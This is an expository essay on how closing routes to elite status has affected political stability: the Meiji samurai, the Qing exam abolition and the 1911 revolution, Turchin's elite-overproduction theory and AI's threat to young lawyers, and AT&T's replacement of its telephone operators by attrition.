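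The movement therefore began mainly as samurai opposition and became a broader liberal movement as taxpayers joined it. The samurai provided leaders, experience of government and an initial grievance. They would probably have remained a faction from Tosa without the farmers, who might have had more trouble forming a national organization on their own. Some samurai campaigns stayed focused on the old losses. In Kagoshima, former retainers pressed the government to restore a kind of stipend that rural samurai had funded and owned in common. Hayashi's guide to the documents, *協力高事件*, shows that this dispute continued into the Taishō era, which began in 1912.

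Few ordinary samurai could vote for the parliament that opened in 1890, because the vote was limited to men who paid at least 15 yen a year in national taxes, less than 3 percent of the population. A prosperous farmer could qualify, but a former samurai living on 25 yen of bond interest fell far short. Even so, this small electorate gave most of the seats to parties critical of the government. In the 1892 election, ministers told prefectural governors to stop opposition candidates from winning. The resulting violence killed 25 people, but the parties survived. By 1895 the government was bargaining with the revived Liberal Party for votes, and it made Itagaki home minister in return. In 1898 he and Ōkuma formed a short-lived cabinet of their own, 25 years after Itagaki had resigned over Korea.

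## Closing the ladder to newcomers: China after the civil service exam

Chinese reformers attributed Japan's 1905 victory over Russia to the Meiji reforms, above all to Japan's primary schools. On 2 September 1905 China's Qing dynasty abolished the examinations that led to government office. Unlike the end of the samurai stipends, this decree mainly affected people still hoping to win office.

The dynasty fell less than seven years later. Historians had long suspected a connection, and the economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia tested it in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016). They find that after 1905 more people joined revolutionary groups in the places where the exams had offered the best chances. Most of the percentages below come from their 2015 working paper of the same title.

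### How the examinations worked

The exams began in 605 and were the main route into the elite from 1368. There were three levels, and at each one candidates wrote essays on a fixed set of Confucian texts. They took the lowest exam in their prefecture, a district usually made up of ten to twenty counties.

| Exam | Title of those who passed | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Prefecture, twice every three years | Literati | Exemption from taxes and corporal punishment |
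| Province, every three years | Recommended men | Eligibility for lower offices |
| National, in the capital | Presented scholars | For many, high office |

Passing the lowest exam made a man a member of the gentry. Few of the gentry ever held office, but the title helped them earn a living by managing local affairs, teaching or working as secretaries to officials. In the mid-nineteenth century the gentry and their immediate families were about 2 percent of the population.

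At least two million men registered for each round of the lowest exam, and about 30,000, or 1.5 percent, could pass. A man who took it ten times over fifteen years had a 14 percent chance of passing at least once, if his chance was the same each time. Real odds varied with talent and tuition. The exam had no age limit, so a man who failed could keep trying.

Preparing for the exam took money and years away from work. One estimate, based on a single region, is that a family of five needed about an acre and a half of land to support one candidate, and that 30 to 40 percent of families owned more. Clans also pooled money for promising boys from poor families.

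Historians estimate that 40 to 60 percent of successful candidates had neither a father nor a grandfather with a degree. Critics object that such counts ignore uncles and more distant relatives. In *The Civil Examination System in Late Imperial China, 1400–1900*, Elman (2013) describes a "circulation" of lower and upper elites rather than social mobility. For political stability, though, public belief that the exams were fair mattered at least as much as actual mobility, and the state worked to maintain that belief. Clerks recopied every essay so that examiners could not recognize the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling degrees.

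A candidate's chances also depended on where he lived. The government set a quota of passes for each county, plus an extra quota open to men from anywhere in the prefecture. Most county quotas were 8, 12, 15 or 20, and the government hardly ever revised them. The quotas of 1724 lasted until 1851, when it began raising them to reward places that helped it fight the Taiping Rebellion. Those set in 1873 lasted until the exams ended.

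Every county received its own quota of exam passes, so prefectures with similar populations could have different totals. Qingzhou had 3.8 million people and Xuzhou had 4 million, but Qingzhou was allowed 195 passes and Xuzhou only 167 because Qingzhou had eleven counties to Xuzhou's eight.

### Why the court abolished them, and what came next

China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan between 1842 and 1895, and many intellectuals blamed its weakness on the exams, which rewarded mastery of the classics and ignored science and engineering. In 1901 the court relaxed the rules on the rigid eight-part essay, and in January 1904 it approved a plan to phase out the exams within ten years. Twenty months later the Empress Dowager Cixi, who effectively ruled the country, abolished them immediately.

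The officials who drafted the decree argued that as long as the exams existed, students would gamble on passing them and nobody would found modern schools. They admitted that the government could not afford enough schools and had no teachers for them, and that even with both, training people in modern subjects would take more than ten years. They still thought delay would be worse. So the court knowingly removed the old route into the elite long before a new one was ready.

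After 1905 a family that wanted its son in government had to find him a place at one of the few modern schools or, better, send him abroad. The court gave returning students titles modelled on the old ones, such as quasi-presented scholar. Many gentry families could pay for foreign study, but few commoners could. Incumbents also had more influence over appointments without an open exam to constrain them. In 1906 the government offered some alternatives to men with provincial or national degrees, but not to the far larger number who had passed only the lowest exam or had studied for years without passing.

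Bai and Jia found that prefectures with higher quotas per head produced clearly more new presented scholars in 1904. In 1907, the link between the old quotas and the number of quasi-presented scholars was half as strong and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

News of the decree travelled fast. Liu Dapeng, a member of the village gentry in Shanxi, in the north-west, had heard of it by about 10 September. In December a friend told him that many students were joining new organizations, and Liu wrote in his diary that this would lead to "disasters and calamities".

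### Comparing places with high and low quotas

Groups that aimed to overthrow the dynasty had been forming since 1894, at first mostly among Chinese living abroad. After the revolution they could safely publish their membership rosters, and historians have added names from biographies and memoirs. In their slides *Social Mobility and Revolution*, Bai and Jia (2014) count 1,464 members in the six main groups between 1900 and 1906. They traced 1,277 of these members to home prefectures, in 151 of the 262 prefectures studied. The median age in the largest group was 24.

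High-quota places also tended to be richer and more important, so Bai and Jia compare how much high-quota and low-quota places changed after 1905, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revolutionaries joined from 12 percent of high-quota prefectures and 10 percent of low-quota ones in a typical year before 1905, and from 32 and 20 percent afterwards. The high-quota group rose by 20 points and the low-quota group by 10, so the method attributes the extra 10 points to the abolition. This assumes that the two groups would have risen equally without the abolition. To make that more plausible, Bai and Jia adjust for population, area, cities, rivers, the coast and ports open to foreign trade, and for anything that affected a whole province in a given year.

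Bai and Jia find that a prefecture with a quota per head one standard deviation higher, or about twice as high, became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary in a given year after the exam was abolished. That increase is 48 percent of the average probability for the whole period, about 16 percent. The prefecture also produced 0.38 more revolutionaries a year, about half the average of 0.7. The supplement to the published article (Bai and Jia 2016) uses a slightly different measure of the quota, and its estimates imply that doubling the quota per head raised the probability by 7 or 8 percentage points.

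Bai and Jia also tested whether prefectures with larger quotas per head were more likely to rise up in 1911. That October an uprising in Wuchang, in central China, set off others around the country, and the last emperor abdicated in February 1912. Bai and Jia identified the early uprisings from a map that a Tokyo newspaper published on 3 November 1911. Doubling the quota per head made an early uprising about 5 percentage points more likely, a third of the average probability. This evidence is weaker because it compares prefectures at one moment and has no earlier period to set against it. The estimate is also only marginally significant once they include all their controls for other differences between prefectures.

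### Was it really the exams?

The main difficulty for Bai and Jia's argument is that the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, by far the largest of the six groups, was founded in Tokyo in August 1905, only weeks before the decree. It supplied most of that year's recruits, so membership would have jumped in 1905 even if the exams had continued. This weakens their argument only if the Alliance recruited more heavily in high-quota places for some reason other than the exams. To check, Bai and Jia use the exact dates on which members joined. The origins of the quarter of 1905 recruits who joined before 2 September, the date of the decree, had no significant link to quotas, while the origins of those who joined later were linked to them. This supports their reading, although a group's first few recruits may differ from later ones for other reasons.

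The gap between high-quota and low-quota places did not measurably open before 1905, as it should have if high-quota places had already been growing more rebellious. By the supplement's estimates, doubling the quota made no difference in 1901, 1902 or 1904, and added about 3 points in 1903, too little to distinguish from chance. It added about 9 points in 1905 and 6 in 1906, though the 1906 figure is not significant on its own. Revolutionaries were so rare before 1905 that an earlier trend would be hard to see, so Bai and Jia also studied 92 counties from 1894 onward in Guangdong, the southern province where the movement began. High-quota counties there did not become more revolutionary after China's defeat by Japan in 1895, the failed reforms of 1898 or the humiliating peace settlement of 1901.

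Bai and Jia tested whether people in high-quota places were simply quicker to rebel by looking at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, mainly in the north. High-quota prefectures were no more likely to take part. But most Boxers were landless peasants, and students in the same places could have been more rebellious. The parliament of 1912 is a better check on ideology. Members from high-quota prefectures were no more likely than others to belong to the radical Nationalist Party, although these prefectures sent more members of every party.

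Quotas might still reflect some hidden feature of a place that began to matter only after 1905, such as political connections. To test this, Bai and Jia used small rivers as a source of differences in quotas that had nothing to do with politics. County towns usually stood on rivers, and a typical county contained one or two small ones, so a prefecture with more small rivers tended to have more counties and a larger quota for the same population. Qingzhou had 21 small rivers and Xuzhou 18. Bai and Jia found that small rivers were unrelated to a prefecture's importance for transport, its crops, or its droughts and floods. The effect remained when they used only the differences in quotas that rivers explain. It also held when they instead used differences that came from changes in a prefecture's exam success in the decades before quotas were first set in the fifteenth century.

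The river estimates are much larger, between 17 and 27 points for a doubling of the quota. Bai and Jia suggest that the simple comparison is too low because well-connected places did better after the abolition and had less reason to rebel. But the rivers may also have affected politics after 1905 independently of the quotas, since prefectures with more counties had more magistrates and more local government. The river test is good evidence that the effect exists, but the 7.7-point estimate is a safer guide to its size.

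### Four explanations

High quotas could have led to revolution in several ways, and Bai and Jia tested four of them.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | What Bai and Jia found |
|---|---|---|
| The state was losing control, and high-quota places felt it most | Tax revenue should have changed there after 1905 | No significant change in land tax, internal tariffs or customs |
| Existing elites resisted | Places with more presented scholars and senior officials should have produced more revolutionaries | No significant effect |
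| Modern education spread revolutionary ideas | Its influence should have jumped in 1905 | Students in Japan did raise participation, but no more after 1905 than before |
| Would-be elites lost their prospects | Quotas should have mattered for entry to the elite before 1905 but less afterwards | They did |

They favour the loss of prospects and formalize it in a small model, adapted from Passarelli and Tabellini's work on unrest. A commoner joins the revolution if

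*pλ*(*η*₁ − *η*₀)(*w*₁ − *w*₀) ≥ *μ* + *ε*.

*w*₁ − *w*₀ is the extra income that elite status brings. His chance of reaching that status is *η*₀ as things stand and *η*₁ after a successful revolution. *p* is the share of others who join, and *λ* measures how easily people cooperate. The right side is the cost of joining, where *μ* is the same for everyone and *ε* is specific to him.

The exams gave people in high-quota prefectures the strongest reason to leave the system alone, so their incentive to revolt rose most when the exams ended. In an invented example, elite status is worth an extra 100, and a revolution would give anyone a 12 percent chance of it. Under the exams, a man in a high-quota prefecture has a 10 percent chance, so his expected gain from a revolution is 2. A man in a low-quota prefecture has a 5 percent chance, so his expected gain is 7. After the abolition, both have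 a 2 percent chance and an expected gain of 10. The gain has risen by 8 in the high-quota prefecture and by 3 in the low-quota one.

Economists call this the prospect of upward mobility. They first used the idea to explain why poor voters do not demand more redistribution, since those voters hope that they or their children will one day be rich. It suggests that a government can keep the loyalty of far more people than it promotes, as long as they think they have a chance. China had long had many more candidates than places, which shows that a surplus of candidates does not bring down a government by itself. But the prospect of promotion did not guarantee peace, since the leader of the Taiping Rebellion had repeatedly failed the exams.

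The model also predicts a larger effect where people cooperate more easily, and Bai and Jia find this. Quotas mattered less in prefectures where people spoke several dialects, which must have made organizing harder. But the model avoids the free-rider problem by assuming that only those who take part gain. That assumption is more reasonable for educated revolutionaries than for peasants, because a new government would need officials and would probably choose them from among its supporters.

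### Aspirants or incumbents?

Bai and Jia make a good case that the top of the old elite did not drive the revolution. There were few presented scholars and senior officials, and they could use their money and connections under the new rules.

The case is less clear among holders of the lowest degree. Quotas determined both a student's chance of passing the lowest exam and how many men in a prefecture had already passed it. Those men were incumbents, because they had a title and its privileges, but they were also aspirants, because the abolition ended their hopes of a provincial degree and an office. A high quota therefore meant more disappointed students and more disappointed degree holders, and Bai and Jia's data cannot fully separate the two groups.

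Hu Hanmin, later a leader of the Nationalist Party, is the most quoted witness, but he fits neither group neatly. He asked, "If the exam were not abolished, who would have joined the revolution?" Born to a poor family in 1879, he had passed the provincial exam in 1900, so he already had a degree that made him eligible for office when he joined the Alliance in 1905. He may have been right about his followers, but he was a politician speaking after his side had won.

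Other evidence points towards young men with a classical education. Men passed the lowest exam at an average age of about 24, which was also the median age of Alliance members. Bai and Jia found biographies of 63 leading members of the Alliance. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 joined a revolutionary group before 1905 and 20 afterwards. Of the 31 with some modern education, 17 joined before and 14 afterwards. The sample is small, but the shift is in the direction we would expect if ending the exams had radicalized people who had studied for them.

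So the aspirants' share in the revolt looks larger than the incumbents', provided that aspirants include degree holders who were still hoping for office.

### What the local gentry did instead

Many men who already belonged to the gentry seem to have reacted by becoming more corrupt, which did not require joining anything. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. Local gentry collected surtaxes on top of the regular taxes to pay for local public goods. The state supervised them, and a man caught behaving corruptly could lose his right to compete for a higher degree. After the exams were abolished, there were no higher degrees to compete for, so he had much less to lose by being corrupt.

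Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a member of the gentry could pocket 30 from the surtaxes, a higher degree would be worth 1,000 to him, and the state catches half of all offenders. If he has an 8 percent chance of the degree, stealing costs him 40 on average in lost prospects, so he stays honest. If his chance is only 2 percent, stealing costs him 10, and he was probably doing it already. The abolition of the exam in 1905 removes this penalty for both men, but only the first changes his behaviour, by starting to steal. Corruption should therefore have risen most where prospects had been best. Hao and colleagues find that prefectures with better prospects of upward mobility had more anti-elite protests after the abolition.

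The study uses protests as a stand-in for bad local government because nobody recorded embezzlement systematically. But protests could also have risen because the late Qing reforms brought new local taxes to pay for schools and police, which villagers had reason to resent. Comparing prefectures deals with this problem only if the new taxes were no heavier in places with good exam prospects.

Still, the finding shows that closing a route to promotion can cause unrest among people who never meant to use it. It also complicates the argument about aspirants, because if gentry in high-quota places became greedier, some people there may have turned against the dynasty over how the gentry treated them rather than over losing a chance at a degree. Bai and Jia tested a related idea, that the gentry stopped providing public goods, by checking whether quotas mattered more in places with unstable weather,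 where relief and irrigation were most needed. They found that quotas did not matter more there, but their test would miss gentry who kept the canals open and overcharged for them. The students who joined secret groups in Tokyo were probably not the villagers who protested against the gentry, so both effects may well be real.

### How far the evidence reaches

Membership lists capture only part of the revolution. About one listed member in eight has no known home prefecture, but this would distort the result only if the gaps were related to quotas and changed in 1905, which seems unlikely. A bigger limitation is that the lists cover national organizations and stop in 1906, the year before the Alliance split into many groups. The Wuchang uprising also began as a soldiers' mutiny, and ordinary soldiers would rarely have appeared on such lists.

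Two million candidates registered for each round of the lowest exam, while the lists contain fewer than 1,500 revolutionaries over seven years, not all of whom had ever been candidates. Even if the true number was ten times higher, more than 99 percent of the candidates did not join. By comparison, the samurai revolts had involved about one rebel for every twelve families. Jia, in *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*, a summary for general readers, writes that losing this route upward "instigated individuals to rebel". That may be true of those who joined, but most candidates found something else to do or waited, and the study does not follow them.

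Students in Japan were a separate source of revolt. By one estimate, about 20,000 Chinese studied abroad between 1900 and 1911, nine-tenths of them in Japan, where exiled revolutionaries were recruiting. Prefectures that sent more students produced more revolutionaries both before and after 1905, and allowing for this barely reduces the effect of exam quotas. These students had found the new route into the elite and were better placed than most candidates at home, so lost prospects do not explain why they joined. They may have been moved by new ideas and by seeing a stronger country.

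The government they opposed was also unusually weak. It had lost several wars and owed large indemnities to foreign powers, and many Chinese resented its Manchu rulers as outsiders. Because Bai and Jia compare prefectures that were all under this government, they can show where abolishing the exam did the most damage, but not whether a richer state, with enough schools and posts ready in 1905, would have kept the young men's loyalty.

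## More graduates than posts: the theory of elite overproduction

A surplus of educated people is not enough by itself to bring down a state, as China's examinations showed. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, argue that a surplus becomes dangerous when ordinary people are also becoming worse off and the government is short of money and trust. Turchin expects AI to add to this elite overproduction by taking work from young lawyers. The evidence for the full theory is thin, but there is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who earn less than their schooling led them to expect are more willing to protest.

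### From Goldstone to Turchin

Goldstone set out the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). He argued that in seventeenth-century England, a long rise in population produced too many workers, too many claimants to elite positions and a government that could not cover its expenses, and that civil war followed. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until something releases it. Historians can try to measure the pressure, though nobody can predict what will trigger the release.

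Turchin applied this to the United States in a 2013 paper and then in *Ages of Discord* (2016). In his version, the trouble can start with wages as well as with population. When wages lag behind economic growth, the extra income goes to employers and investors, more people become rich, and some of them want political office. The number of American households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose from 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019 (Turchin, *End Times*, 2023), while the number of seats in Congress stayed the same.

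The theory covers rich people who want power as well as graduates who want professional careers. Turchin told Grossmann (2023), in *Are we overproducing elites and instability?*, that the surplus of rich people is in many ways more serious than the surplus of graduates. Most discussion of AI concerns the graduates.

### The political stress index

Goldstone proposed a single number for the pressure on a society, and Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, revised the formulas. The index, Ψ, is a product:

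Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Component | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential (MMP) | *w*⁻¹ × (*N*urb/*N*) × *A* | *w* is a worker's wage divided by GDP per head, *N*urb/*N* the share of the population living in cities, *A* the share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilization potential (EMP) | *ε*⁻¹ × *E*/(*sN*) | *ε* is average elite income divided by GDP per head, *E* the number of elite members, *s* the number of government employees per head of population |
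| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (*Y*/*G*) × *D* | *Y* is the national debt, *G* is GDP, *D* the level of public distrust in the state |

Falling relative wages raise the mass term. So do a larger urban population, because people in cities can organize more easily, and a larger share of people in their twenties, whom radical movements recruit most readily. In the elite term, *sN* is the number of government posts, so *E*/(*sN*) is the number of elite members competing for each post. Turchin counts aspirants as part of the elite.

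Because the index multiplies its three components, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. If competition among the elite doubles while mass discontent halves, the index stays the same. Its absolute level has no meaning, since Turchin uses it only to track changes over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has 1,000 people and half of them work for a wage equal to GDP per head, which leaves half the national income for the elite. If there are 10 elite members and 5 government posts, each member receives 50 times GDP per head, and the elite term is 1/50 × 10/5 = 0.04. If the elite doubles to 20 while the posts and the income stay fixed, each member receives 25 times GDP per head, and the elite term becomes 1/25 × 20/5 = 0.16. Doubling the elite quadruples the index because it halves each member's income and doubles the number of members per post.

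*End Times* illustrates the same idea with a version of musical chairs. There are 10 chairs, so one person loses if 11 play, 10 lose if 20 play, and 20 lose if 30 play. Some losers start to break the rules, and Turchin calls them a counter-elite. In his theory, they are dangerous because they can organize the discontent of everyone else.

The jump from one loser to ten depends on starting with almost enough chairs. If 30 people are competing for ten chairs, doubling the players raises the number of losers from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5 rather than ten. In China, where nearly all candidates failed anyway, doubling their number would have roughly doubled the failures. A sudden surplus should therefore be more dangerous than an old one to which people have adjusted their hopes. The index does not reflect this difference, because doubling the elite doubles *E*/(*sN*) whatever its starting value.

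### How much of the American index is data?

Turchin calculated the index for the United States from 1958 to 2012 and found that it began to rise after 1980 and rose very quickly after 2000. He took wages, city populations, age groups, debt and distrust from published statistics, but inferred the size of the elite from wages, assuming that it grows when relative wages are low and shrinks when they are high. The mass and elite terms therefore rise partly for the same reason, so the index contains less independent evidence than its three components suggest.

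By this method, the elite's share of the population had roughly tripled since 1980. Turchin checked the estimate against data on wealth and on candidates for the House of Representatives, neither of which measures graduates. The share of households worth more than $1 million, in 1995 dollars, rose from 2.9 percent in 1983 to 6.3 percent in 2007, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. The estimated tripling lies between those two increases. The number of House candidates grew by 54 percent between 2000 and 2010, but nearly four-fifths of that rise came in the 2010 election alone, and the number fell again in 2012.

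He used the same approach for the decades before the American Civil War, and the calculated pressure rose sharply in the 1850s, as the theory predicts. But the federal government had no fiscal crisis at the time, so he held the fiscal component, one of the theory's three causes, constant. That component therefore played no part in one of the theory's main successes.

### Four surpluses of educated people

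In a blog post on AI, Peter Turchin calls the overproduction of young people with advanced degrees the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. His only reference for this is Goldstone's book, which came out twenty years before the Arab Spring. Four cases show how much of the claim is true.

The historian Lenore O'Boyle made this argument about 1848 in a 1970 article on the "excess of educated men" in western Europe. She thought that the German states and France had trained more men than the professions and the civil service could employ, while Britain's economy offered more openings. But German universities had about 16,000 students around 1830 and only about 12,000 in the 1840s, so any surplus in 1848 consisted mainly of older men still waiting for posts, which is plausible because candidates could wait for years. The link between blocked careers and revolution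 is an inference. Most of the people who died on Berlin's barricades were artisans and workers, and many of the educated men in the Frankfurt parliament that followed were already judges, officials or professors.

Historians can document both a surplus of graduates and the radicalization of students in Germany around 1930. Student numbers rose by about three-quarters from the eve of the First World War to 1931, and tens of thousands of graduates were out of work in the Depression. In July 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor, Nazi students took over the national student union. It is less certain that the lack of jobs caused this, because many students had been on the radical right before the Depression. In 1927 about three-quarters of the Prussian students who voted chose to lose state recognition of their unions rather than break with Austrian unions that excluded Jews.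 Poor job prospects may have moved students from one kind of extreme nationalism to another.

The best evidence concerns the Arab Spring. In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor pointed out that schooling had expanded in Arab countries while jobs remained scarce, especially where the upheaval was greatest. In a 2014 article, they used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's lives and opinions, and found that well-educated people who earned less than their education and background would predict were more likely to protest. The article measured both the income shortfall and protest in the same individuals, which is rare in this literature.

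Campante and Chor's result fits relative deprivation, but they also suggest an opportunity-cost explanation, in which people who can earn little with their education give up less by spending time on politics. Their work supports Turchin only in part. They looked at schooling in general, so many of the disappointed people in their data would not count as an elite. The survey also does not show who brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt.

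Bangladesh is the clearest recent case of a protest over government jobs. In June 2024 a court restored a system that reserved 56 percent of these jobs for particular groups, including 30 percent for descendants of people who fought for independence in 1971. Press reports said about 400,000 graduates competed for 3,000 jobs a year. On those figures, the quotas left 1,320 jobs open, or one for every 303 graduates. Abolishing the quotas would have improved the odds only to one in 133. Most protesters would have failed to get a job either way, so fairness probably mattered more to them than their own chances did.

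On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 7 percent, but the security forces had already killed many people, and the students went on to demand that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. She fled on 5 August. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that up to 1,400 people had died. The surplus of graduates helps explain who began the movement and why, but the killings better explain why it grew into a national uprising.

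Later protesters have also complained about unfair selection. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need*, connects protests in India and Nepal to Turchin's theory. In India, leaks of national exam papers fed a protest movement, and the education minister resigned in July 2026. In Nepal, protesters forced out the prime minister in September 2025 after a ban on social media, and much of their anger was at the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Neither case includes a count of aspirants and posts.

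### Lawyers, AI and the counter-elite

In a post on AI from around November 2023 (judging by readers' comments, as it has no date), Turchin argues that earlier machines mostly displaced people without degrees, who had little power to resist. AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organize, and he thinks young lawyers are the most dangerous of them. Law is a common route into politics, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers.

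The number of lawyers per 1,000 people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010. Turchin argues that the resulting competition split the profession. In his figures, about a quarter of reported starting salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. He expects many in the lower group to become failed aspirants, often with at least $160,000 of debt. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, and predicts "a perfect breeding ground for radical and revolutionary groups".

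Law graduates' salaries still cluster around two peaks. For 2024 graduates, more than a third of reported salaries were between $60,000 and $85,000, and about 23 percent were $215,000 or $225,000, according to LawHub's *Job outcomes and salaries*. Prices rose by about a fifth between 2020, the year of Turchin's figures, and 2024, so neither group was much better off in real terms. For the class of 2025, the overall median was $100,000, up 5.3 percent according to FindLaw. NALP, an association of legal career professionals, reports medians of $84,000 in the smallest firms and $225,000 in the largest.

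But graduates with "no employment prospects", as Turchin put it, have yet to appear. *Preview of the Class of 2024 Employment and Salary Outcomes* (Gray, Taylor and Poulis, 2025) reports a record 93.4 percent employment rate for law graduates who finished about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Some 84 percent had jobs that require bar admission. According to an August 2026 press release listed in NALP's *Jobs & JDs* (2026), strong entry-level employment continued for the class of 2025 despite a sharp drop in hiring by the federal government and public interest groups. This could still change, and NALP (2026) warns law schools against expanding their classes further until the longer-term trend is clearer.

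Turchin told Grossmann that America produces three times too many lawyers and that AI would make it six times too many. The second number follows from the first if AI does 45 percent of the work and demand for legal services stays the same, because three lawyers per job would become about five and a half. But demand may well grow if AI makes legal advice cheaper. A three-to-one surplus is also hard to reconcile with 84 percent of new graduates finding lawyers' jobs, unless only jobs at the top firms count, which fewer than a quarter of graduates get.

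The list of revolutionary lawyers proves little, because lawyers are common in ordinary politics as well. Grossmann notes that law is the most frequent occupation among Democratic members of Congress. One would need to know how many surplus lawyers never joined a revolutionary movement. Turchin also named Mao as a lawyer, but Mao trained as a teacher.

Since then Turchin has applied the theory more to elections than to armed revolt. In a November 2025 essay, listed on his website under *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, he credits Zohran Mamdani's victory in the New York mayoral election largely to young graduates who earn barely enough to live on. He had already told Grossmann that most of America's frustrated elites were "dissident elites" who worked within the law, even if they bent it.

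Turchin has also become a little less fatalistic about how crises end. In his AI post, the usual outcome is revolution, civil war or both. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin, 2025) compares a society heading for crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley, which is hard to stop. But the valley opens out at the crisis itself, and some of the ways out avoid bloodshed. When a reader of the AI post asked what could be done with a surplus elite, Turchin's suggestions included state-created jobs, much like those the Meiji government gave the abler samurai.

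### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection concerns the definition of "elite". In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk separates two versions of the theory. If the elite means everyone with a degree and a comfortable income, he sees no surplus in the United States, where the median household headed by someone with a bachelor's degree earns $117,600. If it means only people in rare positions, such as senators and famous novelists, there have always been too many candidates. He quotes Francis Fukuyama's complaint that Turchin finds overproduction in so many periods because his definition is flexible.

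In *End Times*, Turchin answers that power comes in several kinds, including wealth, office and persuasion, and that no sharp line divides the elite from everyone else. This is a reasonable description of society, but it is a problem for a formula that needs a number for *E*, because a researcher who can choose between counting millionaires, lawyers and congressional candidates can usually find a group that is growing.

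Mounk accepts that the mechanism works in poorer countries whose schools grow much faster than their economies. His example is South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the field could absorb, according to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Student protests brought down the president that year. An American who fails to become a professor can usually find another decent job, but a Korean law graduate in 1960 might have ended up as an unskilled factory worker.

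Recent American figures give the theory mixed support. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026, 42 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 were in jobs that did not require a degree, but Mounk notes that the rate was no higher when he wrote than three decades before. Unemployment is better evidence of change, because recent graduates were more likely to be out of work than the average worker in only eight months between 1990 and 2018 but have been every month since January 2021.

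Turchin's choice of cases is another weakness. He told Grossmann that elite overproduction was the common theme in about 200 past societies that slid into crisis. Because all of these societies had a crisis, they cannot show how often elite overproduction did not lead to one, which is the selection problem again. His American data are a fairer test because each series covers calm decades as well as violent ones, but they come from only one country.

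Critics also suspect that the theory explains events only after they have happened. Turchin's best reply is his 2010 forecast in *Nature* of a spike of instability in the United States around 2020. Nationwide protests did follow in 2020, and rioters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. But one of his reasons was wrong. In 2013 he expected demand for labour to stagnate until 2020 and push wages down, but by late 2019 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent, its lowest in fifty years, and wages were rising. He has since begun a more demanding test. Peter Turchin's *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* includes a 2025 study with Georg Orlandi that forecasts instability in Japan to 2050 under several scenarios, which they plan to check after ten years.

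Some countries have greatly expanded higher education without upheaval. Canada has long had one of the world's highest shares of graduates, and they have not revolted. Turchin can reply that only the ratio of aspirants to posts matters, and that Canada's economy created the posts. The historian Steven Mintz (2026) argues similarly in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* that what became of surplus graduates in the past depended more on whether institutions found room for them than on how many there were. In France, where politicians and newspapers argued over Turchin's theory throughout the autumn of 2026, Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, doubts that thwarted careers are the main reason young graduates are drawn to the far left, since nine in ten people with master's-level degrees have a job six years after leaving education. Those jobs may still be well below what they trained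 for. Turchin opposes restricting access to universities.

Goldstone has made the most important concession, that he understated the role of ideology in the early, causal phases of revolutions. He wrote this in the 25th-anniversary edition of his book, in a passage that a reader quoted under Turchin's AI post. Distressed groups also need a sense of injustice and a story in which the rulers are evil and change is possible, or they only grumble separately. The index has no term for ideology. *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown to Improve Methods*, by Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, lists three things that forecasters cannot yet do, and one is to predict which groups will supply the main support for a radical movement.

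## Shrinking an occupation by attrition: telephone operators and office clerks

American telephone operators and office clerks lost work to machines for much of the twentieth century, with few strikes and no uprisings. One reason is that employers shrank these occupations by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Attrition works fastest where turnover is high, and among the women who worked as operators for AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to internal memos.

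Suppose an exchange has 100 operators and will need 30 once machines connect the calls. If 40 percent leave every year and the company stops hiring, 60 remain after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. If 10 percent leave every year, reaching 30 takes more than eleven years. AT&T needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for automatic equipment, about as long as attrition would take at the higher rate. But the exchange needed a full staff until the changeover, so AT&T filled some jobs that it knew would end then.

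This arithmetic leaves out the harm to many women who were already operators. The process was nearly painless for those who would have taken the job later.

### How AT&T replaced its operators

An operator connected a local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Companies wanted high school graduates with good hearing, clear handwriting and an even temper, and they paid better than factories did. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 held the job at some point. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

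Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to selectors at the exchange, which completed the circuit. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and by 1940 about 60 percent of its telephones had dials.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that AT&T's regional companies changed to dial service one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. They dated the changes from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then compared 261 cities that changed before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that did not. They included only cities with 100,000 people or fewer in 1920, because cities of that size usually changed all at once. Larger cities tended to change earlier, so they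 adjusted for population.

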